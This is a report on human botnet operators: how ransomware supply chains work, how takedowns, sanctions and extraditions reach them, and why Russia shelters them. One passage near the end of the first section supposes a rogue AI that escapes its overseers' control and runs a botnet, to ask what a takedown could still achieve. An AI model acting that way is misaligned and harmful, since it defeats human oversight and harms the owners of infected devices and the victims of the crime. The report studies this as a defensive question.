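# Human botnet operators and the states that shelter them

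## Botnets, the people who run them, and what a takedown removes

A botnet is a network of computers or other devices that a person, called the operator, controls remotely without the owners' consent. The machines in it, called bots, may be office PCs, home routers, webcams or television boxes, and their owners typically notice nothing. In the classic design, every bot takes its instructions from a command server, a computer that the operator rents or has broken into. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass instructions to one another without a central server.

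In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets that together had infected more than three million devices, according to Pplware's *Europol ajudou EUA a desmantelar botnets*; the operators had been selling access to those devices to other criminals. Customers use botnets to send spam, hide where their own traffic comes from, knock websites offline by flooding them with requests, and get ransomware into companies. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. To combat it, an international police campaign called Operation Endgame has since 2024 targeted the services that give ransomware gangs access to victims' systems. Each round of that campaign is a takedown, a coordinated action by police, companies or both to stop a botnet or similar criminal service from working.

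### From one email to a ransom demand

Suppose a clerk at a manufacturing company receives an email with an invoice attached. A spammer has sent the same message to a huge list of addresses on behalf of a paying customer, without singling out this company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency describe the whole supply chain in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), and stress that criminals gain most of their initial access opportunistically and sort through it afterwards.

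The clerk opens the attachment, which starts a loader, malware that installs other malware. Another specialist has already altered the loader's code so that antivirus products do not recognise it. The loader collects basic facts about the PC and sends them to the command server. The PC is now a bot, and the operator can see that it is inside a business network, which makes it worth far more than a home laptop. Qakbot was one such loader. In the U.S. Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* (2025), prosecutors allege that its leader gave ransomware gangs access to infected computers in exchange for a portion of the ransoms.

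Other operators sell access for a flat price, sometimes through an initial access broker. The broker buys footholds in bulk, tests them, looks up the victims in company registers and commercial databases, and resells access to the promising ones for thousands of dollars each. The buyer in this example is an affiliate, a criminal who uses another group's malware in return for a share of the proceeds. The affiliate moves from the clerk's PC to the rest of the network, often with software that security firms sell for legitimate testing, and copies confidential files. The affiliate then runs the ransomware, which encrypts the company's data and usually deletes local backups. Many victims discover the intrusion only at this point.

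A ransomware group leases its software to affiliates through a web portal, which generates a fresh copy with its own encryption keys for each customer. Many portals include a chat channel for negotiating with the victim, and the group also runs a "leak site" where affiliates can publish stolen files if the victim refuses to pay. Victims who pay do so in cryptocurrency, and the payment is split between the group and the affiliate almost at once. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, examined 32 Bitcoin addresses that had received ransoms for Conti, once among the largest ransomware groups. At 17 of them, the payment went straight on to two wallets in an exact ratio. The group's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%. Launderers then pass the coins through several exchanges in smaller amounts and convert them into ordinary money.

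The NCSC and National Crime Agency judged in 2023 that loaders had become less common because attackers could get in more easily without them, using stolen passwords or unpatched devices. Some criminals still used loaders, however. In November 2026 police moved against Gootloader, whose operators planted fake legal documents on hacked websites and infected the people who downloaded them, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

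### Who does the work

Much of what outsiders know about the division of labour comes from Conti. In February 2022 a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal chats, more than 168,000 messages from 463 accounts. Gray and colleagues found that Conti resembled an ordinary software firm. For just one part of the organisation, a manager budgeted about $146,000 a month in salaries for 81 people, 16 of them reverse engineers. Recruiters advertised on mainstream Russian job sites, and some of the staff did not know what their employer did. The five best-connected accounts all belonged to managers, who approved expenses, handed out wages and chased programmers about bugs.

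Gray and colleagues call the core team of a ransomware group "ransomware operators". Running a botnet is a separate job, though the same people sometimes do both. For example, the ransomware group Conti shared members with the group behind the Trickbot botnet.

Developers write the loader and the ransomware, but this work is less of a bottleneck than it sounds. According to the NCSC and National Crime Agency, ransomware is not technically hard to write, one strain's source code was offered for as little as $2,000, and others have leaked for free. Finished code remains usable after its author leaves, though it needs constant small changes to stay ahead of antivirus products.

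Administrators do the constant work of keeping a botnet running. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, lists tasks such as maintaining servers for the control panels, sending the bots new commands and malware, and infecting more machines when numbers drop. Administrators also have to rent servers without getting banned and move when a hosting company throws them out. The evidence comes from forum posts and eleven interviews with people who ran "booters", small services that sell flooding attacks, so it may not fully apply to a group with a payroll, like Conti. The paper describes a distinct shortage of competent administrators in the booter market. The tedium burns people out, and a service whose administrator quits can lose its customers quickly.

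Hosts supply the servers. Some, known as "bulletproof" hosts, ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Affiliates break into networks and do most of the bargaining, and launderers handle the proceeds.

Writing code, tending servers, sending spam, breaking into networks and bargaining with victims all take skill or patience, which people have so far supplied, but the work can be done entirely through a keyboard. A legal identity or a physical presence matters mainly at two points. Somebody must own the hardware that a host rents out, in a building that police can enter, and somebody must turn cryptocurrency into spendable money, which at a regulated exchange means passing an identity check. Conti's staff were careless about this. Gray and colleagues traced $4.3 million from wallets in the leak to Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance, two exchanges that carry out such checks. However, criminals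 can buy many services directly with cryptocurrency, so an operator who wanted only to keep the botnet running would have less need to cash out than one who wanted to buy personal luxuries.

### What a takedown can remove

A takedown can go after four things: the infected machines, the servers and domains, the money, and the people.

Defenders can cut an operator off from infected machines without seizing anything the operator owns. The usual method is sinkholing, which redirects the machines to a server that the defenders control. A peer-to-peer botnet has no command server, so defenders have to corrupt the list of neighbours that each bot keeps. In August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike did this to Sality, a botnet active since 2003, and cut off more than 15,000 machines, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Police sometimes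 go further and send the bots a file or command that disables the malware. Either way, the operator loses control of those machines at once. But a machine that defenders have only isolated still carries the malware until somebody cleans it, and the criminals keep any passwords they have already copied. An operator who is still free can also start infecting new machines, and Sality's operator remains unidentified and at large.

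Seizing command servers and internet domains can silence an entire centralised botnet in a day. In the November 2026 round of Operation Endgame, police and companies took 235 servers and 257 domains from three malware services. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported no arrests, according to Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026). The code, the customers and the knowledge of how to rebuild all survive such a seizure. One of the three services, the password stealer StealC, had already been among the targets in June, when the authorities neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). Its operators adapted their infrastructure and put it back into service, Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026) reports.

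Taking a service offline has some value even if it later returns. Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, found no agreed measure of success but argue that downtime probably spares many potential victims. Europeans who had helped take down the Emotet botnet in 2021 told them that they had expected it to return within months. It took almost a year, which they considered a success.

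Money seized from a criminal group can go back to victims, and a group that cannot pay its staff may stop operating. Operation Endgame has secured or frozen more than €270 million since 2024, according to Presse Augsburg. No police force took Conti's money, but its managers had to disband the group temporarily because they could not pay wages. Their boss had left in early 2022, when a wallet linked to him held about $95 million. A seizure does not remove the ability to earn more. The DarkSide ransomware brand collapsed when police seized the cryptocurrency of the affiliate who had attacked Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline, but affiliates can move to another brand.

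An arrest removes the person who would otherwise rebuild the botnet, along with that person's contacts and passwords. Seized servers can help police make arrests. Investigators used a captured database to identify and detain customers of the SmokeLoader botnet, as ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in 'Operation Endgame' follow-up sting* recounts. After an arrest, the prisoner's colleagues can still run whatever doesn't depend on him. Affiliates are especially hard to tie to one group because they move freely between groups according to commission and availability, as *Showing the Receipts* (2024) explains.

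Police often target several parts of a criminal operation at once, so it is hard to tell which measure did the damage. *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis showing that the ransomware group LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80% after an operation against it, though the group survived. Police had seized its infrastructure and got into its internal systems, and several governments had imposed sanctions on its administrators and affiliates. The figures don't separate the effects of these measures. Some of the drop may reflect affiliates who no longer trusted LockBit to protect them, which could only happen because the group relied on people who could be frightened.

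### Operators out of reach

Removing the operators is the hardest of the four. Wilde and Landi call the arrest and prosecution of cyber criminals the ultimate goal but "rarely achievable". The usual obstacle is that the operators are in another country.

Prosecutors normally begin with an indictment, a formal accusation of a crime, which a grand jury issues in US federal cases. An indictment does not establish guilt, and the US Justice Department notes in its own announcement that it is "merely an allegation". To try a suspect who lives abroad, a state generally needs the other country to extradite them, meaning to hand them over for trial or punishment. Even between states that have agreed to help each other's investigators, extradition is far from guaranteed and delays can last months or years, according to Wilde and Landi. Some states do not cooperate at all. A safe harbor is a state that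 neither extradites operators nor seriously prosecutes them at home.

Governments can also impose sanctions on people they cannot arrest. A sanctions designation freezes a person's or group's assets and forbids dealings with them. It needs no trial and no consent from the state where the target lives. In February 2023 Britain and the United States designated seven men linked to Trickbot and Conti, and published their real names. A designation does not put anyone in custody, and it has an effect only if the target has assets that the designating country can freeze, or partners who fear that country's law.

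These measures all require a person to accuse, hand over or name. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control. If one ran a botnet, there would still be infected machines, servers and possibly some money to seize, but no operator to arrest. How much of a takedown's lasting effect could defenders still get if there were no people to reach?

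## How operators are identified and arrested

To arrest an operator, police must learn his name and then wait until he is in a country that will hand him over. Both steps can take years. Operators work under nicknames and often pay for their servers in cryptocurrency, so an investigation usually starts with an alias, an email address or an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Investigators then look for a link between that trace and the operator's private life.

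### The traces that lead to a name

The FBI followed a long series of small clues to identify Denis Obrezko, a Russian programmer whom Thailand extradited to the United States in 2026. US prosecutors accuse him of helping Void Blizzard, a group that stole emails from Western governments and companies on Russia's behalf. They do not claim that he ran a botnet, but the same kinds of clue lead investigators to botnet operators. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, has summarised the FBI's sworn statement of its evidence.

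In June and July 2024 a private company, probably Microsoft, warned the FBI that hackers were targeting US and European organisations. Agents connected the hackers' fake email accounts to a second set of accounts, and those to cryptocurrency payments made in 2024 and 2025. One payment led to an internet provider in Samara, Obrezko's home region in Russia. The email address behind the payments was directly linked to a Google account in Obrezko's real name. Someone had used that Google account to register X and Instagram profiles and a PayPal account with Obrezko's phone number and date of birth. Several of the profiles had the same username and photograph.

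An internet connection in Samara does not identify anyone by itself, so the case against Obrezko depends on the combined evidence. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told RFE/RL that the FBI did not seem to have found Obrezko through "one catastrophic mistake". In his view, a hacker can be very good at breaking in unnoticed and still be bad at protecting his identity over a long investigation. Obrezko has pleaded not guilty, so a jury may have to decide how strong the evidence is.

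Cases like this probably make the method look more effective than it is, because court papers describe the trails that led to a name. An operator who used a separate phone number, email address and username for every purpose would leave a shorter trail, which prosecutors would never publish.

Command servers can also supply evidence. Prosecutors in California allege that Searzhudin Aktulaev, a Russian national, helped infect users of a freelance-work website with malware that gave the attackers remote control of their computers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that thousands of those computers were contacting a command domain hosted in the United States, where a database listed thousands of victims. An email account the attackers had used contained a shared document with shopping logins and personal details for hundreds more. Records like these show what happened and how many people were affected,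 but investigators also need login records, payments or messages to identify the attackers. A customer database is more useful for this because it can list the suspects themselves, as SmokeLoader's did.

Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, which anyone can still read years later. The ledger shows account addresses instead of names, so a payment identifies somebody only if the address also appears in an outside record, such as that of an exchange that checked the customer's passport. In Obrezko's case the outside records involved an email address and an internet provider.

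People also help identify operators. Governments offer rewards for information, insiders and hostile hackers publish a gang's files, and police sometimes read a gang's messages while it is still operating. Private chats helped investigators of both the Zeus and Trickbot gangs. Each investigation ended with a public accusation against a Russian man who has yet to appear in court.

### GameOver Zeus and Evgeniy Bogachev

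Zeus was malware that stole online banking logins. Its author, known as "Slavik", sold copies to other criminals, including a Ukrainian who called himself "Tank". FBI agents in Omaha began investigating the thefts in 2008, and by 2010 the losses had reached at least $79 million. In 2009 the agents found and began monitoring the chat server that Tank's crew used, which ran a messaging system called Jabber, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine's failed cybercrime investigation* (2021). Reading the logs and sharing them with Russia and Ukraine was nearly a full-time job for one FBI contractor, Jason Passwaters. The journalist Brian Krebs wrote on his blog, Krebs on Security (2015), that one of his sources had hacked the gang's Jabber server.

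The chats mixed details of thefts with talk about toys and expensive holidays. Such personal remarks help investigators link an alias to a real person. The agents also had to work out each person's role. They first thought Tank was the leader, because he received the first alert whenever the malware reached a promising bank account. They eventually concluded that he was Slavik's most valued customer, and apparently the only crew member who spoke to Slavik directly. Tank was Vyacheslav Penchukov, who performed publicly at raves as "DJ Slava Rich".

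Information also leaked to the hackers. In April 2010, Passwaters read a message in the logs in which another hacker warned Tank that the FBI was watching and said he had seen the logs himself. Only a few agents were supposed to know the logs existed. The Americans suspected a corrupt official in Ukraine of the leak. The crew changed their nicknames but kept using the server for another month.

Police in the United States, Britain, Ukraine, Russia and the Netherlands agreed to arrest dozens of suspects on the same day, 29 September 2010. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, repeatedly postponed its part, and in early October said its officers had lost track of Penchukov. When they finally raided homes in Donetsk, they detained five people, none of whom stayed in custody for long. Penchukov's flat was empty and looked freshly cleaned. A former SBU officer told MIT Technology Review that a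 colleague had been able to warn suspects in advance, and that Penchukov used his connections to have the case against him dropped. The Americans had hoped that Russia's security service, the FSB, would raid the home of Maksim Yakubets, who laundered the crew's money, but the FSB stopped answering them and no raid took place that day. Police in three countries arrested dozens of lower-level suspects.

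Ukraine's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so even an honest raid would not have brought Penchukov before an American judge. He lost that protection when he left the country, and Swiss police arrested him in Geneva in 2022. He later pleaded guilty in the United States.

Slavik had moved on to GameOver Zeus, a version that appeared around September 2011. It was a peer-to-peer botnet, so it had no single command server to seize. Security researchers estimated it had infected between 500,000 and one million computers, and the FBI put the losses at more than $100 million.

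Prosecutors started their case against Slavik without his real name. In September 2012 they filed sealed charges that covered a person known online as "lucky12345", and a court in Omaha unsealed them in April 2014. Soon afterwards, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware* announced charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, then 30, of Anapa in southern Russia, and tied him to the nicknames "Slavik", "Pollingsoon" and "Lucky12345". Garrett Graff reported in Wired in 2017 that investigators had identified Bogachev through an email address connected both to a server that the gang used and to Russian social media accounts in his name.

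The US Justice Department named Bogachev on the same day it announced that it was taking the GameOver Zeus botnet away from him. A federal court in Pittsburgh had authorised the FBI to sinkhole the botnet, redirecting infected computers to substitute servers. The FBI collected the IP addresses of the computers that connected and passed them to a government cybersecurity team, which shared them with other countries and with companies that could help victims remove the malware. According to the department, the police never looked at the contents of anyone's computer. Authorities in more than ten countries took part, with technical help from the security companies Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike. In a parallel operation, they seized command servers for Cryptolocker, ransomware that GameOver Zeus had helped to spread.

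The sinkholing depended on the botnet's design and a court order, so it would have worked just as well if investigators had never learned who Slavik was. Knowing his name allowed prosecutors to charge him and the FBI to offer $3 million for information leading to his arrest. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that he was still free.

### Trickbot and "Stern"

Trickbot dates from 2016 and infected millions of computers, stealing passwords and card details and installing other malware, including ransomware. Authorities tried to take down its servers in 2020 and again in 2024, according to SecurityWeek. They also caught some of the people allegedly involved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Extradited to United States to Face Charges* describes the case of Vladimir Dunaev, an alleged member who had been living partly in Russia's Yakutsk region and partly in Southeast Asia,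 and whom South Korea extradited in 2021. Trickbot's leader was still known only as "Stern".

The 2022 leak of Conti's chats also exposed Trickbot, because the two groups shared members. Another leak, TrickLeaks, exposed more of Trickbot's members. Chat logs are good evidence of what people did under their aliases, including who approved payments and who took orders from whom. They are less reliable for identifying legal names, because members mostly address each other by nickname.

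In February 2023 the United States and Britain sanctioned seven men, including Vitaly Kovalev, whom they regarded as a senior figure in the Trickbot group. In May 2025 Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, said that Kovalev, a 36-year-old Russian, had founded Trickbot and led it under the names "Stern" and "Ben", BleepingComputer reported. The BKA had analysed the leaked chats, according to heise online's *BKA names identity of the suspected boss of the Trickbot gang*.

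The public claim that Kovalev was the boss came more than two years after his name was published. Investigators have to establish a suspect's role separately from his identity, and the role can greatly affect the charges. German prosecutors want Kovalev as the ringleader of a criminal organisation, a more serious accusation than membership. No court has tested the claim that he is Stern. The BKA believes he is in Russia.

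If Kovalev is Stern, he is also very rich. ThreatCluster's *EU Sanctions Notorious Ransomware Operator 'Stern' Linked to Trickbot Group* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that the United States, the EU and Britain announced sanctions in July 2026 on a network that includes him, and that wallets associated with Stern had received over $300 million in ransom payments. Blockchain records can support such a figure without showing who holds the wallets.

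Germany publicly identified Kovalev during a phase of Operation Endgame in which investigators obtained 20 international arrest warrants, took down more than 300 servers and seized over €3 million in cryptocurrency, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). heise online's *Operation Endgame 2.0* reports that investigators in Germany identified 37 suspects and that prosecutors in Frankfurt published wanted notices for 18 alleged members of the Trickbot and Qakbot groups.

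A wanted notice with a photograph can bring in tips and make a suspect's business partners nervous. But the suspect also learns that he risks arrest if he travels, so prosecutors who publish one probably don't expect to catch him by surprise.

### The sealed charge and the wait

Prosecutors in the United States can instead keep the charges secret. A grand jury indicts the suspect, and a judge seals the indictment so that neither the public nor the suspect sees it. Prosecutors then wait for him to visit a country that will arrest him. This works only while he believes he can travel safely, so a leak like the one in the Zeus investigation could ruin it.

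Aktulaev's case shows how slow the process can be. He and others allegedly used about 255 fake accounts to send infected Excel files to some 80,000 freelancers between June 2016 and November 2017. A grand jury in California indicted him on 1 June 2021. The indictment stayed sealed for more than five years, until after he had arrived in the United States, according to CBN's *Russian national arrested in Cyprus has been indicted in US*. Cypriot police arrested him in May 2025. The Supreme Court of Cyprus rejected his challenge to extradition, and Cyprus handed him over on 28 August 2026.

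By then almost nine years had passed since the last of the alleged attacks. The investigation and indictment took about three and a half years, the wait for an arrest almost four more, and the proceedings in Cyprus fifteen months. Prosecutors had the least control over the wait for an arrest, the longest stage, because they can strengthen a case or send a request faster but cannot make a suspect travel abroad.

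Police catch other suspects much sooner. Sergei Filimonov, a Russian web developer, allegedly helped steal bank logins by buying search-engine adverts that led to fake banking pages. Warminsky (2026) reports in *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US* that a grand jury in Atlanta indicted him on 4 November 2025, and that he pleaded not guilty there on 4 September 2026, after the country of Georgia had extradited him. In December 2025, US authorities seized a web domain that held login details for thousands of victims and publicised the seizure at once. Georgian and Estonian police helped find and arrest Filimonov. The published indictment is partly blacked out and seems to name at least one more defendant. A common reason to hide a name is that police are still looking for the person.

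Sharman, Regan and Lyngaas reported for CNN that Obrezko flew to Phuket on 31 October 2025 and that Thai officers arrested him on 6 November in a joint operation with the FBI. The officers took his laptop, phone and digital wallet from his hotel room. An arrest abroad can therefore also produce new evidence, because the suspect has brought his devices to a place where police can seize them.

Obrezko first appeared in a Boston court on 9 June 2026, about seven months after his arrest. Raymond reported for Reuters that Obrezko faces a single charge of conspiring to gain unauthorised access to a protected computer, and that the court is holding him without bail.

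A country that wants a suspect detained abroad usually sends a warrant directly or asks Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a "red notice". This is a request to police everywhere to find the person and hold him provisionally, but each country decides whether to act on it. Germany has obtained one for Kovalev, which will do little unless he leaves Russia.

After an arrest, a local court considers whether the extradition request meets the conditions in its own law and in any treaty between the two states, but it does not try the suspect. Typically the judges check that they have the right person and that the alleged conduct is a crime in both countries, and a government minister often makes the final decision. The suspect can object at each stage, for instance by arguing that the charges are political or that he would be treated badly in prison, and he can appeal.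 He normally has little to lose by trying, since he would otherwise be sent abroad for trial. Sometimes Russia files a rival request for its own citizen, based on charges in Russia, and the court then has to choose between the two requests.

### Kelihos and 911 S5

Police have caught two alleged botnet operators in this way at about the time they moved against the operators' networks. Peter Levashov, a Russian, ran Kelihos, a peer-to-peer botnet that sent spam and installed malware. Spanish police arrested him in April 2017 while he was on holiday in Barcelona, and the FBI began sinkholing Kelihos at the same time. Russia also sought his extradition, but Spain sent him to the United States in 2018. He pleaded guilty that year, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to time served.

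Security companies had taken down earlier versions of Kelihos in 2011 and 2012, but a new version followed each time. No comparable revival is known to have followed the 2017 operation. Levashov's arrest may explain the difference, but the FBI also cut off the infected machines, so it is unclear how much either measure achieved alone.

911 S5 rented out other people's internet connections. According to US prosecutors, free VPN programs secretly enrolled home computers in the network, which reached more than 19 million IP addresses, and criminals paid to hide behind them. Its alleged administrator, a Chinese citizen named Yunhe Wang, was arrested in Singapore in May 2024. The service had shut down in 2022 and returned under a new name while Wang was free. This time the authorities seized domains and servers belonging to both versions, and the US Justice Department said it had ended the attempt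 to rebuild. Wang was unusual among the suspects here in that he was not Russian and was arrested where he lived.

### Moscow's complaint and the prisoner exchanges

US prosecutors keep charges secret and wait for suspects to leave Russia. They have few other options, since Russia refuses to extradite its own citizens. Russian officials have accused the United States of "hunting" Russian citizens around the world. This is partly true, but the courts of the country where a suspect is arrested decide whether to hand him over, and he can contest the request there with a lawyer.

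Russia has sometimes recovered convicted citizens through prisoner exchanges. Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin, a businessman with links to the Kremlin, in Sion in March 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice accused him and others of making tens of millions of dollars by trading shares on information stolen from US computer networks (*Russian National Extradited for Role in Hacking and Illegal Trading Scheme*). A US court sentenced him to nine years in prison, but he returned to Russia in 2024 in a large exchange that also freed Americans from Russian jails. Roman Seleznev, a hacker serving 27 years for stealing payment card data, went home in the same exchange.

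In February 2025 the United States released Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy involving the cryptocurrency exchange BTC-e, after Russia freed Marc Fogel, an American teacher. US prosecutors said hackers and ransomware gangs had laundered money through Vinnik's exchange, though he was not a hacker himself.

An exchange puts a convicted man beyond the reach of US warrants, and it may reassure others that Moscow will look after them. But operators cannot count on being exchanged, because governments choose whom to ask for. Klyushin was an unusual case, since US authorities had tied him to a Russian military intelligence officer charged with hacking the Democratic Party in 2016. Yevgeny Nikulin, whom Czech police arrested in 2016 over the hacking of LinkedIn, was sentenced to seven years in 2020 and went home only in 2023, when the United States deported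 him.

### How often it happens

Arrests of Russian hackers abroad on US warrants were common until 2021 and have been rarer in the five years since, according to RFE/RL. The war in Ukraine may be part of the reason. European countries closed their airspace to Russian airlines in 2022 and made visas harder to get, so fewer Russians now pass through the places where Nikulin and Klyushin were caught. People who know they might be wanted have also had a decade of news reports about such arrests to learn from.

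Such arrests never stopped, though. Georgia detained Dariy Pankov, accused of developing malware, in October 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Malware Developer Arrested And Extradited To The United States*. South Korea extradited Evgenii Ptitsyn, whom prosecutors call the administrator of the Phobos ransomware. The department's *Phobos Ransomware Administrator Extradited from South Korea to Face Cybercrime Charges* says that Phobos affiliates had attacked more than 1,000 organisations. Police in Rome arrested Aleksei Volkov, a Russian in his twenties who helped ransomware gangs attack US companies. He pleaded guilty, and a court in Indiana sentenced him to 81 months in prison, according to the department.

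The pace of extraditions may be picking up again. Between June and early September 2026 the United States secured the extradition of Obrezko, Filimonov and Aktulaev, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). In November Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a Kazakh accused of stealing data from US hospitals and schools and demanding ransoms for it. Help Net Security's *Suspected ransomware affiliate extradited to US over $500 million in extortion demands* (2026) quotes FBI figures of 157 extraditions in 21 months, an increase of 121%. Those figures cover every kind of crime and suspects of any nationality, so they are weak evidence about Russian hackers in particular.

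Few of these men ran a botnet. Of the three Russians extradited in the summer of 2026, only Aktulaev allegedly controlled a network of infected computers, and his case concerned malware from 2016 and 2017. Bogachev and Kovalev, the leaders investigators have worked hardest to name, have not visited a country that would arrest them.

Bart van den Berg, who was a lead intelligence analyst at the Dutch government's National Cyber Security Center, was astonished that Obrezko had gone to Thailand. Obrezko had worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017, according to the FBI, and the company that employed him at the time of the alleged hacks was working for the Russian government. State protection can be very valuable in Russia, but van den Berg suggested that Obrezko might have "overestimated his protection."

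## How a state becomes a safe harbor

Article 61 of Russia's constitution bars the government from extraditing Russian citizens, with no exception for serious crimes. Parliament cannot amend that article by the ordinary procedure. If American or German prosecutors asked for Bogachev or Kovalev, no Russian official could lawfully hand them over, regardless of the evidence.

The United States and Russia also have no extradition treaty. This matters mostly for people whom Article 61 does not cover, such as a Ukrainian operator living in Moscow. Russian law lets the government hand over a foreigner without a treaty if the other state promises to do the same. US law generally allows extradition only under a treaty, so the United States can promise little in return. The two countries signed an agreement in 1999 that lets each ask the other for evidence, such as bank records or witness statements.

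Russia is not unusual in refusing to extradite its citizens. Germany's constitution forbids extraditing Germans except to EU states and international courts, and Ukraine's protected Penchukov until he left the country. Such states normally try their citizens at home instead for crimes committed abroad. Russia can do this too, because Article 12 of its criminal code covers offenses that Russians commit in other countries. A safe harbor differs in that it rarely holds these trials. For example, Russia is not known to have charged Kovalev with anything, although Germany has publicly accused him.

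### The two cybercrime treaties

Russia has refused to join the Budapest Convention, a major cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, and has proposed another treaty. Members of the convention must make hacking a crime and help one another collect electronic evidence. A member that refuses to extradite a suspect only because he is its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors if asked. The convention has 82 members, including the United States, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Kazakhstan, Russia's neighbour, ratified it in October 2026, as lifenews.kz's *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество в борьбе с киберпреступностью* (2026) reports.

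Russia helped draft the Budapest Convention but was the only member of the Council of Europe never to sign it. Its stated objection is to Article 32, which lets investigators in one country open data stored in another without asking that country's government, if the data are public or someone entitled to disclose them agrees. Russian diplomats call this a threat to sovereignty. Alexander Seger, former head of the secretariat of the convention's committee, says they misread the article. An October 2025 analysis in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes that G8 ministers agreed on the same provision in Moscow in 1999. It concludes that Russia had little interest in effective cooperation and wanted a treaty that gave governments control over information.

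Russia's 2021 draft of a UN cybercrime treaty would have covered extremism, incitement to "subversive" activity and the "rehabilitation of Nazism", according to Meduza. Western governments joined the negotiations and had these offenses removed. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It lists eleven kinds of crime, including illegal access to computers, interference with data and systems, and money laundering. Running a botnet would fall under several of them.

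Russia's prosecutor general signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025 (Interfax, 2025). On 4 December 2026 the convention had 96 signatures but only three ratifications, and the United States had not signed (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification (Help Net Security, *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*). A few more ratifications are on the way, as lawmakers have voted in favor in Kazakhstan (Qazinform, *Kazakhstan to join international cooperation in combating cybercrime*) and Nicaragua (ABC Color, 2026, *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU*).

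Russia has not ratified the treaty it proposed. Konstantin Kosachev, a deputy speaker of the upper house of parliament, told reporters in April 2026 that he expected ratification by the end of the year, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026) reports that an official in the prosecutor general's office said in October that the domestic steps toward ratification were under way. Russia also plans to attach reservations, but their extent is still unknown.

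Even with Russia as a member, the convention would probably change little for an operator in St. Petersburg. Each member decides whether to treat the convention as a legal basis for extradition. Azerbaijan has said that it will, and Vietnam will do so only with states that do the same, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Article 61 of Russia's constitution would protect Russian citizens from extradition in any case. Like the Budapest Convention, the convention requires a member that refuses to extradite its own citizen to put the case before its prosecutors, but those prosecutors can still decide that the evidence is too weak.

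Other members might then complain that Russia was breaking its obligations. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* discusses whether they could take Russia to the International Court of Justice under the convention's disputes clause. They could do so only if Russia does not opt out of that clause when it ratifies, and it probably will. The only three states to have ratified so far, Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, have all opted out.

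Russia is now concentrating on a supplementary protocol, and talks on it begin in Vienna in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Russia's draft as the broadest on offer, with offenses ranging from extremism to inducing suicide and a catch-all clause for other harmful acts. In November 2026 Grigory Lukyantsev, the Russian foreign ministry's commissioner for human rights, listed what the protocol should punish. Judging by ComNews' *МИД РФ призвал расширить конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026), only two items on his list, the criminal use of AI and illegal access to personal data, come close to what botnet operators do.

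### The informal bargain

Russian law would allow the trials, and researchers usually attribute their rarity to an unwritten bargain between hackers and the state. *Take the bribe but watch your back* (Sherman, 2024), an article for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes the terms: hackers should attack mainly foreigners, avoid undermining the Kremlin's foreign policy, and respond when officials ask for something. Some hackers also pay for protection, which Russians call a *krysha*, or "roof".

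An operator can build the promise to spare Russians into the malware. The program checks the computer's language settings or keyboard layouts when it starts and shuts down if it finds Russian. Many versions also check for the languages of other former Soviet states, whose police are more likely to work with Russia's. According to Sherman, most Russian malware avoids domestic systems in this way. For *The Hidden Threat*, an RFE/RL report, a former Russian hacker told Eckel (2025) that hackers leave Russian companies alone to avoid official attention.

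Anyone can examine the code, so there is little doubt that this happens, but it is weaker evidence of a bargain. An operator with no protector would do the same, because a robbed Russian company would complain to Russian police, who can arrest him without another country's help. The case of the Lurk gang, which robbed mainly Russian victims, is consistent with either explanation. Police arrested its leader, Konstantin Kozlovsky, in 2016, and a Russian court imprisoned 21 members in 2022. Kozlovsky claimed that an FSB officer had told the gang to choose targets inside Russia, but nobody has confirmed this.

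The evidence for payments is better, because a Russian court has ruled on one case. In 2016 Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, who headed an FSB counterintelligence department in the city of Perm, discovered that a group of hackers was selling stolen payment card data, and he asked them for a bribe. He eventually took about $1.7 million, and he acquired expensive cars, real estate and 100 gold bars. In February 2022 a different agency, the interior ministry's computer crime department, arrested six of the hackers, who told investigators they had been paying him. In April 2024 a court sentenced Tsaregorodtsev to nine years in prison and fined him 320 million rubles, about $3.5 million.

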